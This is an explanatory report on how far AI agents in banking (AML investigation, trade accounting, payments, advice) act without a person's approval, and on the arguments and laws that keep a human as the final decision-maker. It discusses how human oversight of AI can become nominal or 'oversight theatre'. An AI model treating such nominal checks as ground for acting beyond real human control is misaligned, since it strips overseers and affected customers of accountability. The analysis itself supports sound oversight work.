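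Amalgamated expects the agent to cut the time for a detailed investigation by about 98%, a projection it made by comparing its present workflow with what the agent should be able to do. If the projection is right, a five-hour case would take about six minutes. FIS presents the saving as time that analysts no longer spend assembling data, but by the estimate it cites, assembly takes only 40% to 60% of an investigation. Even if the agent did all the assembly, the remaining two to three hours of analysis would have to shrink by at least 95%. The analyst would have the final say, but she would spend only a few minutes on a conclusion the agent had already reached.

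Measured savings are smaller. The consultancy McKinsey has seen banks cut human processing time in these investigations by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. That is about what a bank would save by automating data assembly alone. McKinsey also found the agents' reports more complete than analysts' when judged against a checklist, though a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. It expects that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may have to check quality and keep decisions traceable, so some checking also passes from people to software. Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer, Hans-Georg Beyer, told McKinsey that "all judgments remain with our team".

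AMP, a financial company in Australia and New Zealand, has adopted a similar system from the outsourcing firm Genpact. Separate agents assess the customer's behaviour, transactions, profile and earlier alerts, and the system then recommends the next step. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* reports that the bank takes no regulated action without an analyst's approval. Genpact expects the system to cut the time per case by up to 80%.

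Starling seems to have gone further. Its agent investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Nobody could read the file in that time, so any human review must come afterwards. Starling has not said how much review there is, or whether it happens before the decision takes effect. Bernadette Smith, its chief customer and banking officer, expects this work to depend in future on AI agents rather than larger teams of analysts.

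### Agents for accounting, payments and advice

In other departments, banks have started to describe AI agents as colleagues. Goldman Sachs and Anthropic have been building agents to account for trades and vet new clients. Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, compared them to a "digital co-worker" in MPost's *Goldman Sachs And Anthropic Develop AI Agents* (2026), when the project was at an early stage. Accounting for trades is well suited to dividing work between agents and staff. If Goldman and its client both record a sale of 10,000 shares, nobody needs to investigate. If the client's record shows 1,000, an agent might collect the documents before a person finds the cause and decides how to resolve the mismatch.

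Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, describes Payment Pete, a digital employee at the bank BNY that has a login and works directly in the bank's systems. Its human manager trains it, checks its quality and gives it something like a performance review, according to the chief executive, Robin Vince. Vince doesn't say whether the manager approves each of Pete's tasks. Managers don't normally do this for their staff, and if Pete's manager doesn't either, the manager is on the loop.

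At UBS, agents send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example when a client's annuity is about to mature and the money needs to be reinvested. Anand and Bautzer, in *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques*, report that once an adviser has decided on a transaction with the client, agents can place the trades and complete the transfers. The adviser makes the final decision on each transaction, but the agents choose most of what comes to the adviser's attention. Morgan Stanley is building agents that suggest strategies and help to construct portfolios. Its head of AI for wealth management, Koren Maranca, says that people will oversee the agents at all times and that the agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

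Sometimes the customer makes the final decision. In November 2026 Starling announced that customers could ask its assistant aloud to pay a plumber or send money to a relative. The assistant prepares the payment and the customer authorises it with a tap, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026). At the same bank, however, an agent may decide alone whether a payment looks like money laundering.

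Some tasks involve too many cases for staff to approve each one. Barclays uses Anthropic's model Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). If staff spent 30 seconds checking the model's work on each email, they would need 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour days. That might be worthwhile if the model drafted replies about clients' money, but not if it only sorted the emails into queues.

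### How much runs without a person?

The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI every two or three years. In the 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 75% of 118 firms were using AI. They reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making.

Many of the automated uses were "semi-autonomous", meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Lending software with cut-offs at 5% and 15% fits that description because it refers ambiguous cases to underwriters, yet it decides 700 of the 1,000 applications itself. The 2% figure therefore doesn't show that people made most of the decisions.

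The regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI. Detailed questions about agents were answered by 105 firms, and 80% of those had deployed them. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for four levels of autonomy. The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm could report several levels.

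| Level | What the agent may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommend, while a person decides | 80% |
| Action within rules | Carry out actions that fit rules set in advance | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Both editions give a figure of 2%, but for different things. In 2024 it was a share of all uses of AI, including older predictive models. In 2026 it is a share of firms, about two of the 105, and covers only agents, so an ordinary scoring model that refuses loans automatically would not count.

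The 46% figure is more informative about who has the final say. In these firms, some agents act without a person approving each action, because somebody approved the rules beforehand. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 93% of financial firms with agents had given them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. The two surveys covered different firms, but much of the gap between their figures probably comes from how they defined autonomy. If acting within set rules counts as autonomy, the British figure rises from 2% to at least 46%.

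Firms are more cautious when an agent's action would move money or settle a customer's case. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, including plans for the next year. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned uses. According to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, 13% of financial institutions in Hong Kong already use agents and another 56% plan to. Firms there have also started with internal work such as back-office processing and customer checks.

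The share of firms using AI in a given way is a poor guide, however, to the share of decisions made that way. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten firms accounted for 62% of the high-impact AI systems in the British survey. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is a large bank, its agents could handle more cases than those of dozens of small firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the survey results describe only the firms that took part, and that they are difficult to compare with 2024 because the respondents and questions changed.

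The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at its meetings in late 2025 questioned whether a person could stay in the loop, approving each action, when firms use AI agents. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. People would then be on the loop, supervising the system instead of approving each action, but only around half of the firms in the 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

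## Why keep a person as the final decision-maker?

Before a firm stops having a person approve each decision, it should know what that approval is for. Five arguments support giving a person the final say, and each has at least one premise that may be false.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone must answer for a harmful decision. Nobody can discipline or sue software. A person can fairly answer only for what she chose. | A person must choose. | Responsibility |
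| Transparency | People affected by a decision deserve reasons they can contest. A person can give reasons, and a model may not. | A person must decide and explain. | Responsibility |
| Information | Some relevant facts are missing from the data. A person knows them and uses them well. | Decisions improve when she has the final say. | Results for the firm |
| Robustness | Models learn from the past, and conditions change. People notice the change and react well. | She limits losses when the model fails. | Results for the firm |
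| Diversity | Firms with similar models make the same mistakes together. People's judgements differ. | Human decisions make the market steadier. | Results for the market |

The arguments about responsibility would hold even if the person never made a decision more accurate, but loan records and market prices can disprove the arguments about results.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A bank can question or dismiss a loan officer, and a customer can sue the bank over what she did. Some countries also hold senior managers personally liable. Without such people there may be a *responsibility gap*, in which a decision harms someone and nobody can answer for it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, lists the kinds of gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, privately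 or in public, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. The officer who approved the bakery's loan seems to close all of these gaps.

Keeping a person as the final decision-maker closes gaps in accountability only if that person has real control. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, argue that control enables people to get good outcomes from AI and accountability motivates them to, so the same people need both. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what happens when people are held accountable without enough control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

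One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. A pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working if it gave the pilots a set time to take over. The autopilot had done that, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

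A bank could arrange its lending the same way without meaning to. Suppose it validates its model once a year and requires an officer to approve every refusal. The hurried officer from the earlier example then misses that the model used another company's accounts. The model has passed validation, and her name is on the decision. If the bank disciplines her and does nothing else, the accounts will get mixed up again.

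Elish doesn't think every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. A loan officer is more exposed to blame because the file that would reveal the mistake is on her screen. But Elish studied press coverage and public opinion, and a court might judge the officer differently.

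People seem to notice when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, but an AI system let participants choose from six, four, two or only one of them, depending on their group. In the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the rest, while the groups with two, four and six options did not differ. All groups held the developer equally responsible, so participants with one option did not make up for feeling less responsible by blaming the developer more.

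Decisions were also more accurate only in the group with a single option, which was the group that felt least responsible. The participants were novices with nothing real at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, a bank should not expect an officer's signature to make her much more careful if all she can do is click "approve".

### Answering for a rule

The weakest premise in the accountability argument is that people can fairly answer only for decisions they made themselves. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who sets the rules for an AI agent can owe an explanation for what it does under them. In their example, a research-group leader has an agent manage her email, and it declines so many meetings that a student loses supervision. The leader saw none of the refusals, but she owes the student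 an explanation because she could have written better instructions beforehand.

Her answer doesn't have to be an admission of guilt. She may be able to justify the refusals, or to show that she could not reasonably have known about the gap in her instructions. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither. If her instructions were good and the software failed to follow them, its provider must answer too, but she must still answer in full.

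By the same reasoning, the staff who set a bank's cut-offs owe an explanation to an applicant the software refuses, even though none of them saw her file. Accountability then requires a named person who controls the rule, but not a person who reviews each decision.

Defenders of case-by-case approval can reply that people can easily use rules to avoid responsibility. The person who approved a cut-off may have changed jobs by the time it does harm. Baum and colleagues themselves warn of "oversight theatre", in which a firm keeps written rules and inspection records that change nothing. They also leave open who should compensate the applicant. An officer's approval at least links each decision to one person and a known date.

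Approval of individual cases can also be for show. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Most research finds that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so the requirement makes a poor system easier to defend without making it safe. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff review.

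Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors, who chose to use such a system, bore more of the responsibility than the officers who ran it. A lender could similarly call a weak credit model decision support and blame its staff for the model's errors. Green studied governments but notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere.

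Green does not propose removing the person, but would require an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned human check works, and win public approval before it starts. Public approval doesn't apply to a private bank, but the bank could adopt the requirement for evidence. Before counting its officers as a safeguard, it could use its own loans to show that their overrides do better than the model.

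### Reasons that a customer can contest

Suppose a bank refuses a bakery a loan and the owner asks why. A loan officer can say that sales fell last year, and the owner can reply that roadworks closed her street. Many countries require lenders to give reasons whether or not a person made the decision, so this argument for human decisions depends on a person giving better reasons.

Software can often give reasons too. A simple scoring formula can show how many points the bakery lost because its sales fell, and the same figures will always produce the same answer. An officer's impression that the owner was evasive is much harder to contest.

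People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Green cites experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. People make such shifts without realising it. An officer who sees an estimate of 11% may look harder for weaknesses, find the drop in sales and sincerely give that as her reason, although she might have dismissed it if the estimate had been 4%.

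In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it sometimes changes the sentence, and when it does, it is part of the reason for that sentence.

A stated reason can be useful even if it is a poor account of what went on in the loan officer's head. If the bank says that falling sales were the problem, the owner can show that they have recovered, and the bank must then lend or find a better reason. This only works if somebody at the bank will listen and can reverse the decision. Customers could have a right to ask that person to review a refusal made by software, but Green points out that they have to ask after the harm is done, and many lack the knowledge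 or the means.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgement on the grounds of individual justice rather than accuracy. Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them, and Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A default model is built to generalise from earlier cases, so its 11% estimate for the bakery means that about 11 in 100 similar businesses failed to repay.

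Loan officers also generalise. An officer who trusts a bakery owner for knowing the cost of each loaf has probably learned to do so from other owners. Whether a lender owes an applicant the individual attention that a court owes a defendant is also unclear. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that European law had embraced such a right but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. In any case, the argument for individual attention applies much better to loans and frozen accounts than to share purchases, since a pump maker has no claim to a fair hearing from a fund deciding whether to buy its shares.

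### Lueck, Asness and trades that nobody can explain

The fund's investors have a claim to know why it holds the pump maker's shares. Martin Lueck co-founded AHL, a pioneer of quantitative investing, and later Aspect Capital, which manages $9 billion. In the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, he refuses to put his name to a model if "I have no idea why it took these positions". One of his main reasons for leaving Man Group in 1995, after it had bought AHL, was to tell investors more about what drove the trading models. He thinks this openness matters most when markets are under stress and a model's behaviour is harder to interpret, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading*.

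Lueck wants a person to understand the hypothesis behind a rule, and is then content for a computer to trade on it without a person approving each trade. *Systematic profits*, an interview with him from the 2000s, describes the programme behind Aspect's fund as completely systematic. He welcomes language models for organising data and running tests, but wants researchers to think about what they are testing instead of giving a machine data and asking it to find relationships.

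Cliff Asness, who founded the investment firm AQR, by contrast told the Financial Times in 2025 that AQR was "surrendering more to the machines". The firm trades on some patterns that its researchers cannot explain, and it uses machine learning to decide how much money to put into trades. Machine learning produced about a fifth of the signals in AQR's flagship fund that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). Asness concedes that this approach will be harder to explain to investors after a bad period, but considers it "clearly worth it". Lueck calls Asness persuasive but still disagrees with him.

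They disagree partly about whether an explanation is evidence that a pattern will last. A firm could test this by tracking explained and unexplained signals after both go live. If the explained signals hold up better, Lueck's rule improves returns. If they fade just as fast, the rule costs investors money, and he would have to defend it by arguing that a manager should be able to tell clients what he is doing with their savings.

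### What people know that the data leaves out

Soft information, such as what the officer learned by visiting the bakery, improves a bank's lending only if officers use it well. Using the bakery's figures, take 100 applicants whom the software would refuse, each with an 11% risk of default. Suppose officers review them all and approve 40. If they chose at random, four or five would default. The bank makes money on the loans only if no more than three do, and after paying $200 for each of the 100 reviews, it can afford only two. The officers must therefore use what they know to avoid more than half of the defaults that random selection would produce.

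Green's evidence from American courts is discouraging. Judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A loan officer may not know whether her impression of a borrower is soft information or prejudice. Even an unprejudiced officer may neglect what she knows, because people give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

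A bank can also turn some soft information into data, for example by adding a box for roadworks to the application form. Officers then have an advantage only in cases that the form did not anticipate. To find out whether those cases are common enough to justify the cost of the reviews, the bank can use its loan records to compare officers' decisions with the model's on the same applicants.

### When conditions leave the model's experience

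The default model mentioned earlier, built on years of low interest rates, might not fail until rates rose. Trading systems built on language models can fail sooner. *Profit Mirage*, a paper Sury cites, found that the best of these systems lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended. But this is another case of look-ahead bias, and it doesn't show that a person would have traded better.

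The accidents Elish describes count against the premise that people react well. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbuses, and their flying skills may have decayed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, and part of the reactor core melted. Human factors research has found that people are bad at taking over in an emergency at the last minute, and reliance on AI could make investors worse at it. According to the CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025), MIT researchers found reduced activity in brain regions linked to memory and reasoning when people used a language model to write essays, though this is weak evidence about portfolio managers.

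Lenders have more time than pilots to respond to a problem. A credit committee may have weeks to work out why defaults are rising, so the robustness argument is stronger for loans than for trades that take milliseconds. The committee could monitor the model and stop it without approving each loan, but officers who handle individual cases may notice trouble earlier. For example, three bakeries on one street may complain about the price of flour months before any of them misses a payment.

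A person who can step in may do it at the wrong time. BNN Bloomberg's *AQR's Cliff Asness says AI has now taken over parts of his* (2024) recounts how Asness said in late 2019 that it was time to put more weight on cheap shares, which then slumped against those of fast-growing companies during the pandemic. One bad call proves little about human judgement, but Asness is among the most experienced people in the industry.

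The fund manager Jack Forehand invests by formula because he cannot control his emotions and biases. The formula limits their influence on his decisions, and a veto would increase it again. In *The Human vs. The Quant*, written during the pandemic, Forehand (2020) admits to feeling sure that he saw the crisis coming and could have sold at the top and bought back at the bottom, though he knows that none of this is true.

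A partial remedy for false memories like Forehand's is to record each proposed veto, and the reason for it, when it is made. The firm can then compare the vetoes with what the model would have earned. This may take years, because a veto meant for crises can be tested only in a crisis. The pandemic was one such test for lenders, and it produced some of the best evidence on human overrides.

### Many judgements or one model

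If dozens of funds build on the same two or three language models and read the same news, they may buy and sell the same shares at once. Alejandro Lopez-Lira of the University of Florida found that strategies produced by language models show "very strange, correlated trading behavior", according to WatersTechnology's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 Bank of England speech, Hall used a thought experiment to argue that AI trading agents could make markets more efficient in good times but might also threaten their stability.

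Better individual decisions can produce a worse market. Suppose twenty funds each estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically wrong by 10%. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average estimate is typically wrong by about 10/√20, or 2.2%. Now suppose all twenty adopt the same model, which is typically wrong by 4%. Each fund's estimate has improved, but the average is now typically wrong by 4%, because identical errors cannot cancel. If the share price follows the average, it has become less accurate.

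The advantage of human variety is easily lost, however. Analysts read the same reports, went to the same universities and talk to one another. In this example, a correlation of only about 0.12 between their errors would make the average of their estimates wrong by 4% too. Managers who approve whatever the shared model proposes add no variety. Funds could instead get variety by using different models.

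Individual funds also have little incentive to preserve this diversity. A fund that keeps its slightly worse human estimates bears the cost alone, while every investor benefits from the steadier market. Even if the diversity argument is right, it is a better reason for regulators to worry about shared models than for any one firm to keep its managers.

### If the person makes results worse

The two kinds of argument can conflict. In the invented bank from earlier, six of every hundred loans go bad when the model decides alone and seven when officers use the model. On the bakery's figures, the extra bad loan costs the bank $29,400, or $294 per loan, not counting the officers' pay, and leaves one more borrower in default.

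A bank that keeps its officers so that somebody can answer for each decision must think the expense is worthwhile. Its borrowers may disagree, since they would probably pay much of the cost through higher interest rates. The bank could spend less by letting the model decide and having officers hear appeals from refused applicants. That would help the bakery's owner if she appealed, but not an applicant who didn't appeal because he assumed the computer must be right.

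## What do the rules require of the person who decides?

The EU, the United States, Britain and Singapore all let banks refuse some loans without a person approving the refusal. But some of a bank's duties to a customer depend on whether a person made the decision, so a bank can change those duties by putting a loan officer at the end of the process. Regulators and judges then have to work out whether the officer actually made the decision.

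Suppose a nurse, Maria, asks her bank for €12,000 to buy a used car. The bank's own model puts her chance of default at 11%, above the 8% cut-off, so the software proposes refusal. An officer opens the file and clicks "confirm" eight seconds later. Maria's credit report lists two missed phone bills, one of which the phone company recorded by mistake. Without that mistake, the model's estimate would have been 6% and the software would have proposed a loan.

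### When the score is already the decision

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. Even then, the customer must be able to give her side, contest the result and have a person step in.

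If a person really makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. A bank might therefore hope to avoid it by having an officer confirm every refusal.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what it knew about her and to erase data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

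In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that the score could itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score also affected the woman significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces it is making an automated decision, which is lawful only under one of the three exceptions.

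The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the customer never complains.

The ruling doesn't say how much reliance on the software is too much. Suppose the software proposes refusing 200 applicants and the officers confirm 197 of the refusals. That sounds like "almost all cases", but the officers may have agreed for good reasons. Any sensible officer would refuse an applicant with a 40% chance of default, even without a score. The bank would have better evidence of independent judgement if officers often reversed the software's proposals for applicants near the cut-off, where a little extra information should matter most.

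Unlike the bank in SCHUFA, Maria's bank calculated the score itself and can explain it. The gap that worried the judges doesn't exist here, so a court could reasonably limit the ruling to outside agencies. But European data protection authorities had already covered in-house scores in guidance revised in 2018. They warned firms not to fabricate human involvement to avoid Article 22. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Eight seconds is hardly enough time to open Maria's credit report, so by that standard the bank's refusal is probably automated.

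### What the customer can find out

The CJEU has also ruled on what a firm must tell someone after an automated decision. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

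The bank could tell Maria that with one missed phone bill instead of two, her estimated risk would have been 6% and she would have got the loan. She would then know which entry to dispute. An explanation that listed only "payment history" and "income" would be true but would not help her find the mistake.

Firms often object that such explanations reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that the firm must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the firm's. National law cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

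This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions. If the bank's officers actually make the decisions, the GDPR requires the bank to explain less about the score, so a customer refused by a person might learn less than one refused by software.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 partly corrects this. It covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that *involves* automated processing, whoever makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for an explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review by a person. The directive requires EU countries to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

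### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 a year earlier, but it was still unamended in late November 2026. The proposal would have let a firm rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. A bank could then have refused Maria's loan automatically without having to argue that its staff could not have handled her application. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

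Member states seem to have agreed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that an early compromise draft among them left the change out. They adopted their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two summaries of that position, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), mention no change to Article 22. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, so the Commission's idea could still return.

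### The AI Act and the officer's training

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. A firm can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that its system only does preparatory work for a human decision. Credit scoring doesn't qualify for that exemption because it profiles people, and the Act excludes any system that does. A bank's credit-scoring model is therefore high-risk whether or not a loan officer reviews the file.

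Article 14 requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

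These duties mostly cover what the officer must be able to do, with little on what she must do on each file. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review, or require a bank to show that its officers ever disagree with the model. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is also modest, given Green's finding that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. But "support" could be a substantial requirement if regulators take it to include enough time. On that reading, a bank that gives its officer 400 refusals to confirm in a morning has arguably not supported her.

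The Act also gives people affected by a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. As under the Consumer Credit Directive, this right applies whether or not a person made the final decision.

None of this binds Maria's bank yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original start date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

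### American lenders must give the real reasons

Who makes the decision matters much less in American credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

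The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders that combine scoring with human judgement. If the score caused the refusal, the reasons the lender gives must be factors the scoring system used. If the applicant passed the scoring and an underwriter then refused her, the reasons must come from the underwriter's review. Maria's bank would have to tell her about the missed payments. If the officer had picked "insufficient income" from a menu because it was listed first, the bank would have broken the rule, even though the refusal was lawful.

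The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty, and that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the true one. The circulars only interpret the regulation, so the duty is the same whether or not they are still in effect. The bureau can withdraw guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025, but it must follow a formal process to change Regulation B.

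Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies because the bank used Maria's credit report. The bank must name the credit bureau that supplied the report and tell her that she can dispute mistakes in it. It must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA made roughly the same argument about its own role to the court in Luxembourg, and lost.

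Maria would still have a reasonable chance of finding the mistake, because the notice would mention missed payments and she could get a free copy of the report. But she has no general federal right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

### What American bank supervisors ask about the model

Bank supervisors focus more on the model than on any single refusal. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies intend their April 2026 guidance on model risk mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

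The guidance recommends *effective challenge*, in which experts critically examine a model and get it changed where necessary. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The officer who confirmed Maria's refusal probably has none of these. She isn't a statistician, her manager may judge her by how many files she closes, and nobody will rebuild the model just because she dislikes it. A bank therefore can't treat her confirmations as a test of its model, however many there are.

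Her overrides could be useful evidence, though. In their 2011 guidance, regulators asked banks to track overrides and analyse how they turned out. If overrides were frequent, or consistently did better than the model, the model probably needed revision. The 2026 section on monitoring suggests that a bank may need to adjust or redevelop a model that no longer performs as expected, but it does not mention overrides. Large banks may well keep tracking them, since they already have the data.

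The agencies also withdrew several older documents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, so the agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls themselves for tools such as Amalgamated's agent for investigating alerts. In April 2026 the agencies planned to ask banks soon for information about their use of AI, including agents.

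Even for ordinary lending software, the guidance may cover only part of what happened to Maria. It applies to the model that estimated her risk at 11%. It excludes software that only follows fixed rules, unless those rules are based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Comparing 11% with the bank's 8% cutoff is a fixed rule, so whether the guidance covers it may depend on how the bank chose 8%. Calculating the cutoff from profits and losses arguably counts as using economic theory, but having a committee pick a round number does not.

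### Brokers and fund managers

These credit rules don't apply to a decision to buy shares in a pump maker, because it doesn't refuse anyone credit. American brokers answer to FINRA, the industry's own regulator, which requires them to supervise their business whatever tools they use. FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists AI agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, what an agent may access and how to track its actions. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and having people regularly check the outputs for errors and bias.

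FINRA presented these as matters for firms to consider and did not create new rules. It also doesn't regulate hedge fund managers. A fund manager owes her investors the same care whether she approves an AI's proposal after eight seconds or after a week, but no regulation specifies how long she must take.

### Britain's named managers

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and then replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider how much it relied on profiling to reach the decision. Unless it uses sensitive data, such as health records, the firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a decision, but it must tell the customer about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to contest it and get a person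 to intervene.

This weakens the incentive to stage a human decision. A British bank that openly uses software to refuse Maria has to offer her these safeguards, which cost fairly little if few customers use them. If it instead relies on the officer's click, it saves that expense but risks breaking the law, because it would not have told Maria that she could ask for a person.

British rules also hold senior managers responsible. Under the Senior Managers regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can take action against her personally if she did not take reasonable steps, for someone in her position, to prevent it. For Maria's loan, that manager would probably be the head of lending. Regulators would ask her how many files each officer had to clear and whether she knew that reviews took eight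 seconds. Individual conduct rules apply to the officer too, but the regime makes it harder to put all the blame on the officer. This fits the argument by Baum and colleagues that whoever sets the rules owes an explanation for what happens under them.

The FCA asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to study whether such rules would still work as AI advances, and published his review in July 2026. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) expects AI to start transactions and carry out decisions within limits that people agree in advance. It finds the current framework sound and proposes no separate AI rulebook. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), this leaves open what happens when there is no longer a human in the loop.

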